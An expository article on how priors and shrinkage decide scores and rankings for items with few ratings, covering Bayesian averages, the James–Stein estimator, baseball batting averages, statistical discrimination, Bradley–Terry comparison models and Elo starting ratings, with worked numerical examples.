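# How priors and shrinkage settle outcomes for items with little human feedback

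## What happens to an item that almost nobody has rated?

Many online services decide what to show by asking people. Shoppers give products stars, viewers like videos, volunteers mark fact-checking notes on a social network as helpful or unhelpful, and paid contractors pick the better of two answers from a language model. A rule, called the aggregator, then turns these judgments into one score for each item, meaning anything that people judge. The service uses the score to make a decision, called the verdict, such as whether to list one film above another or whether to publish a note. This process is called the aggregation of human feedback.

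When an item has only two judgments, or none, the aggregator still has to return a number. Most of that number comes from a prior, an assumption that somebody built in before anyone judged the item. The score or verdict an item gets with no judgments is its default. Once hundreds of people have judged an item, the details of the aggregator often matter little.

### How few ratings most items have

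In many large collections, most items have few ratings. McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025), in *One Platform, Four Languages*, used a quirk of YouTube's search function to draw about 246,000 videos at random and sorted them by spoken language. The median English video had 38 views and one like. About 46% had no likes and 72% had no comments, while the top 1% of videos received 87% of all likes. A like is a cruder measure than a star rating, and many YouTube videos, such as those of family birthdays and homework assignments, may never have been meant for an audience.

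But the same imbalance appears in collections that people do want rated or bought. *Regularization*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses a small public dataset of film ratings from 671 users on 9,066 films. The dataset contains roughly 100,000 of about six million possible ratings. Most of the films have a handful of ratings, and a few have hundreds. On a commercial scale, *ReSID* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, describes a catalogue of 4.17 million items in which under 12% draw 80% of the interactions. The rest still accounted for 38% of the requests in the paper's evaluation, so an aggregator that handles them badly fails a large share of users.

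Ratings are scarce partly for a circular reason, because people can't rate what they never see. McGrady and colleagues note that recommendations drive most of YouTube's traffic and concentrate it on a small part of the site. Another reason is money. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early language model, on human preferences. Its paper on the model, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that about 40 contractors supplied the judgments and that most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each because of the cost. Collecting one judgment per comparison still seems to be normal practice. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four people's judgments of every comparison and kept one of the four at random to imitate typical data collection.

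Published tests can hide the problem. The film chapter drops users with fewer than 100 ratings and removes from its test any film that does not appear in the training data. In *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization*, Salakhutdinov and Mnih (2007) complained that researchers who predict people's tastes often removed such cases, and that their results on the standard datasets looked impressive because the hardest ones were gone.

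### The formula

The simplest aggregator with a prior is a weighted average. Suppose n people have rated an item. Then

score = (n × average rating + k × prior mean) / (n + k)

The prior mean is the score the designer assumes for an item nobody has rated. The prior weight, k, can be read as a count of imaginary ratings. The resulting score equals the plain average the item would have if k more people had each given it the prior mean.

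A little rearranging shows what happens as real ratings come in:

score = prior mean + n/(n + k) × (average rating − prior mean)

An item with no ratings (n = 0) is scored at the prior mean. At n = k, its score is halfway between the prior mean and the average of its ratings. At n = 100 × k, the prior has almost no effect. Shrinkage is this pull towards a preset value, which is stronger when there are fewer ratings.

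The problem is much older than the web. Insurers setting workers' compensation premiums had to decide how far to trust one employer's short claims record relative to the record of employers in general. *The Theory of Experience Rating* (Whitney, 1918) explains the reasoning behind a general plan that a national insurance committee had adopted. The film site IMDb originally ranked its Top 250 with the formula above. The prior mean was the average vote across all films, and k was the number of votes the site thought a film needed before its average could be trusted.

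Suppose the prior mean is three stars. An established item has 500 ratings that average 4.0, and a new item has two ratings, both five stars. Which item ranks higher depends on k.

| Prior weight k | New item (two ratings) | Established item (500 ratings) | Leader | Five-star ratings the new item needs to lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 | new | 1 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.996 | new, narrowly | 2 |
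| 10 | 3.33 | 3.98 | established | 10 |
| 50 | 3.08 | 3.91 | established | 42 |

The established item's score barely changes from row to row, while the new item's falls by almost two stars. With k = 10, the new item trails until it has ten five-star ratings, when it scores 4.00 against the established item's 3.98. With nine, it would score 3.95. The two items switch order at a k of just over 2, and the ratings provide no evidence for or against that value.

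The prior mean can change the ranking too. If k stays at 10 but the prior mean rises from 3 to 3.8, which would be reasonable on a site where most ratings are generous, the new item's two ratings put it ahead again, by 4.00 to 3.996.

### Why a penalty amounts to a prior

Many aggregators have no explicit k. They fit a model to all the ratings at once, with a regularizer that penalizes some parameter values, usually large ones. A common choice is to penalize the square of each parameter. The regularizer stabilizes the estimates and is mathematically equivalent to a prior.

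Call the prior mean m, and let θ be the amount by which the item's true quality departs from m. Each rating r equals m + θ plus random noise with variance σ². Before any rating arrives, assume that θ follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero with variance τ². By Bayes' rule, the probability of any particular θ given the ratings is proportional to

exp(−Σ(r − m − θ)² / 2σ²) × exp(−θ² / 2τ²)

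The best guess for θ is the value that makes this product largest. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2σ² turns the task into making the following as small as possible:

Σ(r − m − θ)² + λθ², where λ = σ²/τ²

The sum is the squared error and λθ² is the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = Σ(r − m) / (n + λ). Adding m back gives the earlier formula, with k = λ.

Salakhutdinov and Mnih do this derivation for a larger model, which predicts each user's rating of each film from hidden traits of both. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) states the same equivalence for a live rating system and lists "sensible defaults for parameters with limited data" among the purposes of the penalty.

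The derivation also gives k a meaning that can be checked, as the variance of the noise in a single rating divided by the variance in true quality between items. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one star around an item's true quality, then choosing k = 10 means assuming that true qualities have a standard deviation of only 0.32 stars, and choosing k = 2 means assuming 0.71 stars. Neither assumption is absurd, and a site with a long archive can estimate which is closer. That estimate may not apply to an item unlike anything in the archive.

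A squared penalty pulls scores towards zero, so somebody has to subtract a sensible average first. *Regularization* lists the failure to do so as a common mistake. On a scale of one to five stars, a penalty on the raw score would give an unrated item zero stars, which is worse than the worst rating anyone could give.

The other is scale. The chapter divides the squared error by N, the total number of ratings in the file, before it adds the penalty, so its estimate for a film has n + Nλ in the denominator and the prior weight is Nλ. If the file doubles in size and λ stays the same, each film needs twice as many ratings to move as far from its default. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, also uses a penalty, which Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, converts into about 8.97 imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness for every note.

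A prior can also differ from case to case. In Salakhutdinov and Mnih's basic model, people with fewer than five ratings got predictions almost identical to the default, which was each film's average. Salakhutdinov and Mnih then built a version in which the films a person has chosen to rate shift that person's prior mean. They tested it on 50,000 users, giving it only the lists of films those users had rated and not the ratings themselves. Its typical error was still slightly lower than that of the film averages, at 1.051 stars against 1.073. A default that depends on what the newcomer resembles is harder to see, because it isn't stored as a single number.

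### When the prior decides the verdict

Every score with k above zero depends partly on the prior. This is usually harmless, but it matters when the verdict also depends on the prior. A verdict is prior-decided if another defensible prior would change it with the same ratings. Formally, let V(R, p) be the verdict from ratings R and prior p, and let D be a set of defensible priors. The verdict under the prior in use, p₀, is prior-decided when V(R, p) ≠ V(R, p₀) for at least one p in D.

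A prior can reasonably be called defensible if someone could justify it without having seen the item's own ratings, for example from how similar items turned out. If D is wide enough, nearly every verdict is prior-decided, so the label means little unless whoever applies it lists the priors they tried. In the example above, the ranking of the two items is prior-decided if the prior mean is 3 and D includes both k = 2 and k = 10.

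The prior often decides how an item with few ratings ranks, but not always. If the new item's two ratings had been one star each, it would trail the established item for every positive k and every prior mean from one to four stars, so those two ratings would decide the order. The prior can also decide the order of items with hundreds of ratings if their averages are close enough. Suppose one item has 500 ratings averaging 4.00 and another has 5,000 averaging 3.99. With a prior mean of 3, the item with fewer ratings leads at k = 2 and the other leads at k = 10.

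Dropping the prior and using the raw average is the row with k = 0, and it is as much a choice as any other row. In the derivation, λ goes to zero when τ² goes to infinity, so the raw average corresponds to a belief that any true quality, however extreme, is as likely as any other. In practice, this lets the first person to rate an item decide its outcome. When *Regularization* fits the film ratings without a penalty, allowing only for how generous each user is, five films tie for first place, including *Erik the Viking* and *Caveman*, and each has exactly one rating. Sixteen films come out more than two stars above average. None has more than two ratings, and every prediction for them in the test data is too high, by between half a star and 1.4 stars. With a penalty, the top five are *Pulp Fiction*, *The Godfather*, *The Usual Suspects*, *The Shawshank Redemption* and *Chinatown*, and the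 least rated of these has 49 ratings. The typical prediction error also falls a little, from 0.882 to 0.863 stars at the best setting.

Other methods that avoid an explicit prior still impose a default. The essay *Bayesian Average Ratings* revisits its author's earlier proposal to sort items by the lower end of a confidence interval around the average, and calls it a hack that works because it favours the items with the smallest probability of being bad. This method counts a lack of ratings against an item, which is a pessimistic default. A site could also refuse to score anything with fewer than, say, ten ratings, but it would still have to decide where to put the unscored items. If it puts them at the bottom of the page or leaves them off, fewer people will see them and they will have trouble reaching ten ratings.

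The effect of a prior is easiest to see in a star average, because the prior mean and k are explicit. The same issue arises in models that score items from pairwise comparisons, in medians made robust to a few extreme raters, in Community Notes, and in the reward models used to train language models. Several of these have no explicit prior, and finding the implicit one means looking at a penalty or at the model's initial state.

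## Why shrink scores at all, and which items lose by it?

Raw averages exaggerate the differences between items, especially items with few ratings. In an exercise in *Regularization*, students simulate 1,000 schools whose true quality is unrelated to their size. Five of the ten schools with the best average test scores have 100 pupils or fewer, and the worst schools are small too. A few lucky or unlucky results can move a small school's average to either end of the list. The next test would probably bring it back towards the middle, and shrinkage makes that correction in advance.

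### The James–Stein result

The last section justified shrinkage by assuming a prior. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, found a justification that needs no prior. If someone estimates three or more quantities from noisy measurements, there is a method whose expected squared error, summed over all the quantities, is lower than that of the raw measurements, whatever the true values are.

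In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, published a simple formula that does this. Take J items and measure their scores in units that make the noise variance equal to 1. Let Xᵢ be the raw score of item i, and let μᵢ be any guess at its true value, made beforehand. Then

estimate = μᵢ + (1 − (J − 2)/S) × (Xᵢ − μᵢ), where S = Σ(Xᵢ − μᵢ)²

The better the guesses fit the raw scores, the more the formula shrinks the scores toward the guesses. If the raw scores lie far from the guesses, S is large and the formula hardly moves them.

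For J items, the raw scores have an expected total squared error of J. The James–Stein estimate always has a lower expected error, which falls to 2 if every guess is exactly right. With 18 items whose true values are each one noise standard deviation from the guesses, the expected total is at most 10.5 instead of 18. If the guesses are off by three standard deviations, it is at most 16.6. Bad guesses therefore remove most of the improvement, but they don't make the expected total worse than that of the raw scores.

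The simplest version of the theorem assumes independent, normally distributed noise of the same known size for every item. James and Stein also showed that the noise need not be normal and that its size can be estimated. But the result requires at least three items. With one or two, no method beats the raw scores for all possible true values. The theorem also applies only to the total error across items, which a site with a million products may well care about. It doesn't guarantee a more accurate score for any single product, which is what that product's maker cares about.

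### Eighteen baseball players

Few people used the result at first. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, listed some reasons, including the statistician John Tukey's remark that the gains in practice would not exceed 10%. They tested it on baseball batting averages. A player's batting average is the share of official turns at bat (at-bats) that end in a hit. Efron and Morris used the averages of 18 players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages over the rest of it.

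Efron and Morris included Roberto Clemente because he was an exceptional hitter and would be a hard case for the method. The other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with 45 at-bats in either of two weekly reports. Because the players had equal numbers of at-bats, the noise in their averages was about equal after a transformation. Efron and Morris then shrank every player's score towards the average of all 18, which replaces J − 2 in the formula with J − 3.

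The formula removed 79% of each player's distance from the group average. In the terms of the last section, the prior weighed as much as about 170 imaginary at-bats, against 45 real ones. Total squared error fell from 17.56 for the raw averages to 5.01 for the shrunken estimates, which were more accurate for 15 of the 18 players.

Most of that gain came from the group average. Pericchi and Pérez (2011) reanalysed the same players in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*. Compared with the James–Stein estimate, predicting .265 for every player, regardless of his own record, gave an error only 13% larger, while using the raw averages gave an error three and a half times as large.

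Efron and Morris acknowledged that this test was small and contrived, and not every collection will gain as much. On the film ratings in the last section, shrinkage cut the typical error by only about 2%, though much of that test consisted of films with plenty of ratings.

### Who loses

Clemente began the season with a batting average of .400. The James–Stein formula shrank this to .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season. Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, used the term "Clemente problem" for the general difficulty that a low total error can hide poor estimates of unusual cases. Clemente is a mild example, because the shrunken estimate was only slightly worse than the raw average, missing by .056 instead of .054. A stronger objection is that anyone who had followed baseball in earlier years would have known that .290 was too low.

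A short calculation shows how unusual an item must be to lose. With σ², τ² and k as in the last section, suppose an item's true quality lies a distance d from the prior mean. Its raw average has an expected squared error of σ²/n. Its shrunken score has

(k/(n + k))² × d² + (n/(n + k))² × σ²/n

The first term is the error from pulling the item's score towards the wrong value, and the second is the noise that remains. Shrinkage increases the expected error when d² > 2τ² + σ²/n.

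With noise of one star per rating and k = 10, an item with two ratings loses by shrinkage if its true quality is more than 0.84 stars from the prior mean. If the prior describes the population correctly, fewer than one item in a hundred is that far from the mean. At ten ratings the threshold falls to 0.55 stars, and about one item in twelve is beyond it. Most items with few ratings therefore gain from shrinkage, including moderately good and bad ones, but the few that lose can lose badly. For the 18 players, Efron and Morris calculated that one player's expected squared error with shrinkage could reach 4.6 times that of the raw average.

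A remedy called limited translation caps how far the formula may move any estimate from its raw average. In one version for the baseball data, the cap was 0.68 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the noise in a player's average. Plain shrinkage had moved Clemente's estimate by 1.56 standard errors. The cap reduces the worst possible error figure for one player from 4.6 to about 1.5, and in theory it keeps 80% of shrinkage's reduction in total error.

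Pericchi and Pérez instead replaced the normal prior with a Cauchy prior, which has much thicker tails. A normal prior gives extreme quality almost no probability, so it pulls every player's average toward the group by the same proportion, however far out it is. A Cauchy prior pulls less and less as the raw average moves away from the group. With the Cauchy prior, Clemente's estimate was .314, and the average squared error for the 18 players was 5% lower than with the normal prior.

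| Player | First 45 at-bats | James–Stein | Capped at 0.68 | Cauchy prior | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .351 | .314 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .329 | .301 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .287 | .282 | .222 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .218 | .238 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .194 | .226 | .200 |

Both remedies help Clemente, but neither can separate a great hitter from a lucky one. Johnstone's good start was luck, and Thurman Munson, a star who started terribly, needed more shrinkage than he got. The cap raised the total error on these data from 5.01 to about 5.8, but a looser cap lowered it to about 4.5.

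A cap on shrinkage can also reverse a ranking. The new item from the last section has two five-star ratings, a prior mean of three and k = 10. If ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the standard error of the item's average is 0.71 stars, so a cap of 0.68 standard errors limits the drop in its score to 0.48 stars. The new item then scores 4.52 instead of 3.33 and ranks above the established item, which stays at 3.98.

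### Taking the prior from other items

The baseball formula used estimates of the prior mean and the amount of shrinkage that came from the 18 players' scores alone, an approach called empirical Bayes. The group's average score estimates the prior mean. The spread of the scores is partly noise and partly real differences, so subtracting the expected noise leaves an estimate of τ², and k follows from that.

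In the baseball data, the players' squared distances from the group average added up to about 19 times the noise variance. Luck alone would have produced about 17 times the noise variance if all 18 players had been equally good. There was little sign of real differences between the players after 45 at-bats, so the formula shrank their averages heavily toward the group average.

An estimate from an archive may not apply to an item unlike anything in it. Empirical Bayes usually assumes, as Efron wrote in a later article, that all the true values are independent draws from one hidden prior. Suppose the archive has a mean of three stars and k = 10, and a new kind of item arrives whose true quality is four stars. With two ratings averaging four, it scores 3.17. It needs ten such ratings to reach 3.5 and 40 to reach 3.8. Its true quality is a full star from the prior mean, which is past the threshold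 at which shrinkage does harm, so its raw average would have been the better estimate from the second rating onwards. Adding more archive data of the old kind would not help, because it would only estimate the same wrong prior more precisely.

Even ordinary items with few ratings can differ from the rest. In *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012) examined about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films. Films with more ratings tended to have higher averages, though some rarely rated films also scored very high. An average over all ratings gives popular films more weight, so it is probably too high a default for an obscure one.

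The number of relevant cases behind a prior also matters. Efron tells of a physicist expecting twin boys who asked how likely they were to be identical. Her doctor had told her that a third of twins are identical, a figure based on perhaps millions of births. Combined with the fact that both were boys, this gave even odds. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to comments on the article, Efron (2010) noted that we would feel differently if the doctor's figure came from just three earlier pairs of twins, even though the fraction would be the same. He also thought it might be undesirable to pull down the score of "the Clemente of drugs", a candidate that does far better than the others tested with it.

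### Which group should an item belong to?

Someone has to decide which other items count as similar. Efron gives an example from brain scans that compared six dyslexic children with six others at 15,443 locations. Analysing the front and back halves of the brain separately gave 281 significant locations in the front and none in the back. Analysing the whole brain by the same method gave 198. The line between front and back was arbitrary, and Efron offers no general rule for choosing which items to group together.

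The same choice is more sensitive when the items are people. In the 1920s the psychologist Truman Kelley gave a formula for estimating someone's true ability from a test:

estimated ability = reliability × test score + (1 − reliability) × group mean

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in ability. It takes the place of n/(n + k) in the shrinkage formula, which here pulls each applicant's score toward their group's average. If the reliability is 0.6 and two applicants both score 70, the one from a group that averages 60 gets an estimate of 66, and the one from a group that averages 50 gets 62.

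The economist Edmund Phelps used this reasoning in 1972 to explain how employers with no dislike of any group might still treat equally qualified applicants differently, which economists call statistical discrimination. Aigner and Cain restated the model in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977) and argued that, when groups have equal average ability, such treatment does not amount to economic discrimination between them. If employers know the group means and pay each worker their estimated productivity, each group's average pay matches its average productivity.

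That is also the statistical case for using group information. In the example, an employer who ignored the groups and shrank both applicants towards a common mean of 55 would estimate 64 for each. Among applicants with that score, the estimate would be two points too low on average for one group and two points too high for the other, and the total squared error would be larger.

The case against shrinking toward a group mean compares people with the same ability instead of the same test score. Two people with the same true ability, one from each group, will on average get estimates four points apart, and the person with the lower estimate can do nothing about the group mean. Aigner and Cain quote two critics, Francine Blau and Carol Jusenius, who regard it as discrimination to treat people as average members of their group, even when the employer is right about the average. Aigner and Cain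 reply that any prediction from imperfect information treats people as members of some class, if only the class of people with the same test score. This is true, but it doesn't show that every class is equally fair to use.

Aigner and Cain also assume that employers' mistakes about group means won't last, because competitors with better estimates will do better. That assumption seems less safe for a website. An employer learns from each person it hires, but an item with a low default score may get too few viewers to show that the default was wrong. The fairness objection matters less for toasters than for people, but many items have authors, and a default for a language or genre also applies to everyone who works in it.

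Groups can fare differently even if their means are identical. Aigner and Cain cite evidence that the SAT, an American college entrance test, predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. Suppose both groups average 60, but the reliability is 0.6 in one and 0.4 in the other. A score of 70 then shrinks to 66 in the first group and 64 in the second, while a score of 50 rises to 54 and 56. High scorers in the less reliably measured group lose, and low scorers gain. The same happens to items in a category that attracts few ratings, because fewer ratings make scores less reliable.

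### The ranking rule matters too

Shrinkage didn't change the order of the baseball players, because they all had 45 at-bats and moved by the same proportion. It can reorder a list when some items have more data than others. Efron and Morris also estimated how common the infection toxoplasmosis was in 36 cities in El Salvador, using blood samples from 5,171 people. The city with the highest raw rate had a very uncertain estimate, and shrinkage moved it to twelfth place.

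A ranking also depends on how the site handles the remaining uncertainty. Suppose each rating is either positive or negative. A new item has two ratings, both positive, and an established item has 90 positive ratings out of 100. Five common rules score them as follows.

| Rule | New item (2 of 2) | Established item (90 of 100) | Leader | Item with no ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | 1.00 | 0.90 | new | undefined |
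| Upper confidence bound | 1.00 | 0.94 | new | 1.00 |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 0.75 | 0.89 | established | 0.50 |
| Wilson lower bound | 0.34 | 0.83 | established | 0.00 |
| Posterior mean, Beta(9,1) prior | 0.917 | 0.900 | new | 0.90 |

The posterior mean is the expected share of positive ratings after combining the prior with the real ratings. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior adds *a* positive and *b* negative imaginary ratings, and the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Both confidence bounds here come from the Wilson interval, a standard 95% range for the true share of positive ratings. The lower bound is the kind of pessimistic rule described in the last section.

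The raw mean summarises the ratings so far, and it works well enough for ranking items that all have hundreds of ratings. The posterior mean suits a site that wants the next viewer to be as likely as possible to enjoy what it shows, but it is only as good as its prior. A uniform prior assumes that a typical item is as likely to please as to disappoint. Beta(9,1) suits a site where about nine ratings in ten are positive, and it places an item with two positive ratings out of two slightly above the norm. If the prior keeps a weight of ten imaginary ratings, that item takes the lead when the prior mean rises above about 0.88. An archive of similar items can help the site decide whether its prior mean should be above or below that value.

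The lower bound is for cases where recommending a bad item does more harm than missing a good one, as with surgeons. New items take longer to rise under it. One with only positive ratings needs 19 of them to pass the established item, compared with eight under the posterior mean with a uniform prior.

Ranking by the upper bound helps a site learn about items that could still turn out to be excellent, because it places them where people will see and rate them. New ratings tend to correct its mistakes. If the new item's third rating is negative, for example, its upper bound falls just below the established item's. Ranking by the lower bound has no such correction, because few people see the items it puts last. But the upper bound gives every unrated item a perfect score, so a site with millions of them could fill its pages with nothing else. The site would have to limit how much of the page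 goes to untested items, depending on how many poor recommendations it will accept today to find better items later.

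## What score does a new item get from a few pairwise comparisons?

People use star scales differently, so many services show them two items and ask which is better. The standard way to turn the answers into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. It gives each item i a score sᵢ and assumes that

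P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Two items with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 means winning 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is set by convention, commonly by making all the scores add up to zero.

The model also assumes a single order of strength. When an item beats one opponent, its predicted chance of beating every other item rises, including items it has never been compared with. Fang and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for cycles such as rock–paper–scissors. A new item with one comparison has no other results that could reveal the problem.

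### Two cases with no answer

The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the scores that make the observed results most probable. Suppose a new item has won its only comparison, against an established item whose score is fixed at 0. The probability of that result is 95% if the new item's score is 3, and 99.995% if it is 10. A higher score always makes the result more probable, so no finite score is best. The same is true for an item that has won all 100 of its comparisons, while the score of an item that has only lost goes to minus infinity.

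The other case involves groups with no comparisons between them. Suppose some people compare French films and others compare Korean films, but nobody compares a French film with a Korean one. Adding 5 to the score of every French film then leaves the probability of every observed result unchanged. The comparisons can therefore rank the films within each group but can't place both groups on one scale.

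The scores have a unique finite solution only if, for every split of the items into two sets, each set contains an item that has beaten one in the other. Ragain, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2018) call such data strongly connected in *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage*. A single new item that has never lost breaks this condition.

### What a Gaussian prior does

The penalty that stabilized star ratings works here too. Suppose each item's score has a Gaussian prior centred on zero with variance τ², and let a = 1/τ². The new item's score is then the s that maximizes

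−log(1 + e^−s) − (a/2)s²

The first part is the logarithm of the probability of one win, and the second is the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

1/(1 + e^s) = a × s

The left side is the predicted chance of a loss, which falls as s grows, while the right side rises from zero. They cross exactly once, so there is always one finite score. After n straight wins the left side becomes n/(1 + e^s), which gives these scores and predicted win rates against the same opponent:

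| Penalty weight a | 1 win of 1 | 5 wins of 5 | 20 wins of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.82 (94%) | 4.10 (98%) | 5.25 (99%) |
| 0.1 | 1.63 (84%) | 2.82 (94%) | 3.91 (98%) |
| 1 | 0.40 (60%) | 1.18 (76%) | 2.13 (89%) |

The new item's score depends only on the ratio of n to a. With a = 1, the item needs 50 straight wins to reach the score that one win gives it with a = 0.02.

The smallest of these weights is in current use. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), a paper on rating language models, subtracts 0.01 times the sum of squared scores, which corresponds to a = 0.02. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI agents on data science tasks, uses the same kind of penalty. As with star ratings, the weight can decide where a newcomer ranks. An established item that has won 900 of 1,000 comparisons against opponents with a score of zero scores about 2.2. A newcomer passes it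 after one win if a = 0.02, but needs 22 wins in a row if a = 1. One win is enough only when a is below about 0.046.

A comparison between two equal items carries as much information as a penalty weight of 1/4, so a prior with weight a counts as about 4a comparisons when the score is near zero. That is four comparisons when a = 1 and less than a tenth of one when a = 0.02. Comparisons between unequal items carry less information because their results are easier to predict, so a new item's score becomes accurate faster if the item is compared with others of similar strength.

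A prior can also take the form of imaginary comparisons. Ragain and colleagues add a tiny number ε of imaginary wins for every item, using ε = 10⁻⁶ in their fitting. If the new item and its one opponent were the only items, the new item would score 13.8 points higher, with a predicted win rate of 99.9999%. The imaginary wins solve the numerical problem, but the scores need further shrinkage before they are used to rank items, and Ragain and colleagues go on to apply it.

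If items in different groups are never compared with each other, the Gaussian prior gives each group an average score of zero for every value of a, because moving a whole group away from zero adds to the penalty without improving the fit. So the average French film ties with the average Korean film, and the average player in an amateur chess league would tie with the average player in a professional one.

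A single comparison between two groups doesn't help much in placing one relative to the other. Suppose each group has 16 teams whose positions within the group are well established, and an average team from one group beats an average team from the other. With a = 0.02, that game puts the winner's group 1.3 points ahead. With a = 1, the gap is only 0.06 points, because separating the groups adds a penalty for all 32 teams.

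### What the prior guarantees

Comparisons can also record how much better one item is. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, defined a family of models that allows this. A designer chooses only the root law f(r), which is the distribution of judgments r that people would give when comparing two equally good items. The probability of judgment r for item i over item j is then proportional to

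f(r) × e^(r(sᵢ − sⱼ))

If f puts half its weight on +1 and half on −1, the result is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, apart from a factor of two in the scores. Spreading f evenly between −1 and 1 allows graded judgments, and the video-rating platform Tournesol has used this version.

With a Gaussian prior, every model in the family has exactly one best set of scores. Fageot and colleagues also proved that the scores are monotone, so changing a judgment in an item's favour always raises that item's score. However, when judgments are graded, adding a narrow win over a much weaker opponent can lower the winner's score, because the model predicted a larger margin.

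They also proved that adding, removing or changing one judgment moves the whole list of scores by at most 4√2 × r_max × τ², which limits the harm from a misclick. Here r_max is the largest possible judgment, and the movement is measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in the scores. The limit disappears if there is no prior, since τ² is then infinite, or if a judgment can be arbitrarily large, as in the versions with Gaussian or Poisson judgments.

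A related limit applies to wins and losses. At the best fit, a × sᵢ equals the sum, over item i's comparisons, of the result (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability of a win. Each term lies between −1 and 1, so an item with n comparisons has a score between −n/a and n/a. With a = 1, one comparison can't move a new item more than one point from zero. With a = 0.02, the limit is 50 points, which is too high to offer protection in practice. These limits apply per comparison, not per person, so someone who submits a thousand comparisons can have a thousand times the influence of someone who submits one.

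Fageot and colleagues simulated 500 items and compared about a fifth of all pairs. A weak prior gave slightly more accurate scores than no prior. But each item had about 100 comparisons, so the small gain is poor evidence of how much a prior helps new items, which have only a few.

### Why the choice of pairs matters

The Bradley–Terry model predicts who wins a comparison, but not which comparisons take place. This complicates empirical Bayes, which takes the prior from the other items' data, because the right amount of shrinkage depends on how uncertain each score is. Ragain and colleagues give an example from American football. NFL teams play mostly within their own conference, so a season's results can rank two teams in the same conference fairly well but leave the gap between the conferences uncertain. An error in the estimate of that gap shifts the scores of all the teams in a conference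 together.

The method first finds the maximum-likelihood scores. It then estimates the covariance of their errors and uses the full covariance to shrink the scores towards a common value. This estimate requires an assumption about which pairs would meet if the season were replayed. One approach keeps the schedule and simulates new results from the fitted model. Another resamples the actual games between each pair of teams, but it can't vary the result for a pair that met only once, and NFL teams play 10 of their 16 games against opponents they meet only once.

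Ragain and colleagues predicted half of the 2016 NFL season's games from the other half. Shrinkage cut the squared error in teams' predicted win rates by 16.8% with simulated results and by 0.9% with resampled games. In basketball, where each team plays 82 games and meets every team in the other conference, the best version cut that error by 9.1% but improved predictions of individual games by less than 1%.

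They also applied the method to baseball, treating each at-bat as a comparison between a batter and a pitcher. It reduced the error in predicted success rates by up to 17.2% when they trained it on 5% of the data. But the method starts from maximum-likelihood scores, which don't exist for players who won or lost every at-bat, so they removed those players. This excluded about 41% of the batters but only 1.6% of the at-bats. The test therefore shows a gain for players with mixed records, but it left out the batters with the least data.

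### Items with no comparisons

Every item with no comparisons gets a score of zero under the Gaussian prior. Comparisons among other items carry no information about it unless something connects it to those items, as *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample* (2024) notes. Features such as a film's director or a video's channel can connect them.

*Spectral Methods for Ranking with Scarce Data* (Varma, Jain and Gilbert, 2020) uses one item's comparison results as evidence about similar items. If films A and B have the same director and A has beaten C, the method counts that as partial evidence that B would beat C. This evidence gets less weight as the distance between the two films' features grows, at a rate the designer sets. With a slow rate, even dissimilar films share results, while with a very fast one, a new film gets no evidence from other films' results.

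Another approach splits a video's score into a part for its channel and a part of its own. Suppose both parts have a prior variance of 1. If a video wins its only comparison, against an opponent at zero, its score rises to 0.67. A new video from the same channel then starts at 0.34, a predicted win rate of 58%, before anyone has judged it.

Using features can also break the model's monotonicity, so that an item's score falls after it wins a comparison. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*. Let each item's score be a learned number β times the amount of some feature it has, and let item A have 1 unit of the feature and item B have 2. When somebody prefers A to B, β becomes negative because the item with less of the feature won. With a = 1, β and A's score both fall from 0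 to −0.40. A now scores below an item C that has none of the feature and that nobody compared with anything.

The inference may be correct, but a person who voted for A would be surprised to see A's score fall. Fageot and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds for a class of features that includes simple categories, such as one channel per video. In their tests on synthetic data, adding good features improved accuracy most when there were few comparisons.

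### Starting values in Elo and TrueSkill

Games and sports often update ratings after each match instead of fitting all the results together. The Elo system, designed for chess, uses the rule

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted probability of a win)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as one small step per game towards the maximum-likelihood scores, with K setting the step size. The final ratings depend on the order of the games. There is no penalty, so the starting rating is the prior, and K controls how fast a new item moves away from it.

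Elo has no universal starting rating. The code for BigCodeArena, a leaderboard for models that write programs, starts every model at 1000. With K = 32, a newcomer who beats an opponent with the same rating gains 16 points. On the same scale, the Bradley–Terry model gives a newcomer about 70 points for one win when a = 1 and about 490 when a = 0.02. The chess federation FIDE calculates a new player's first rating from results against rated opponents. Since 2024 it has added two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 to those results, which is an explicit prior of two games.

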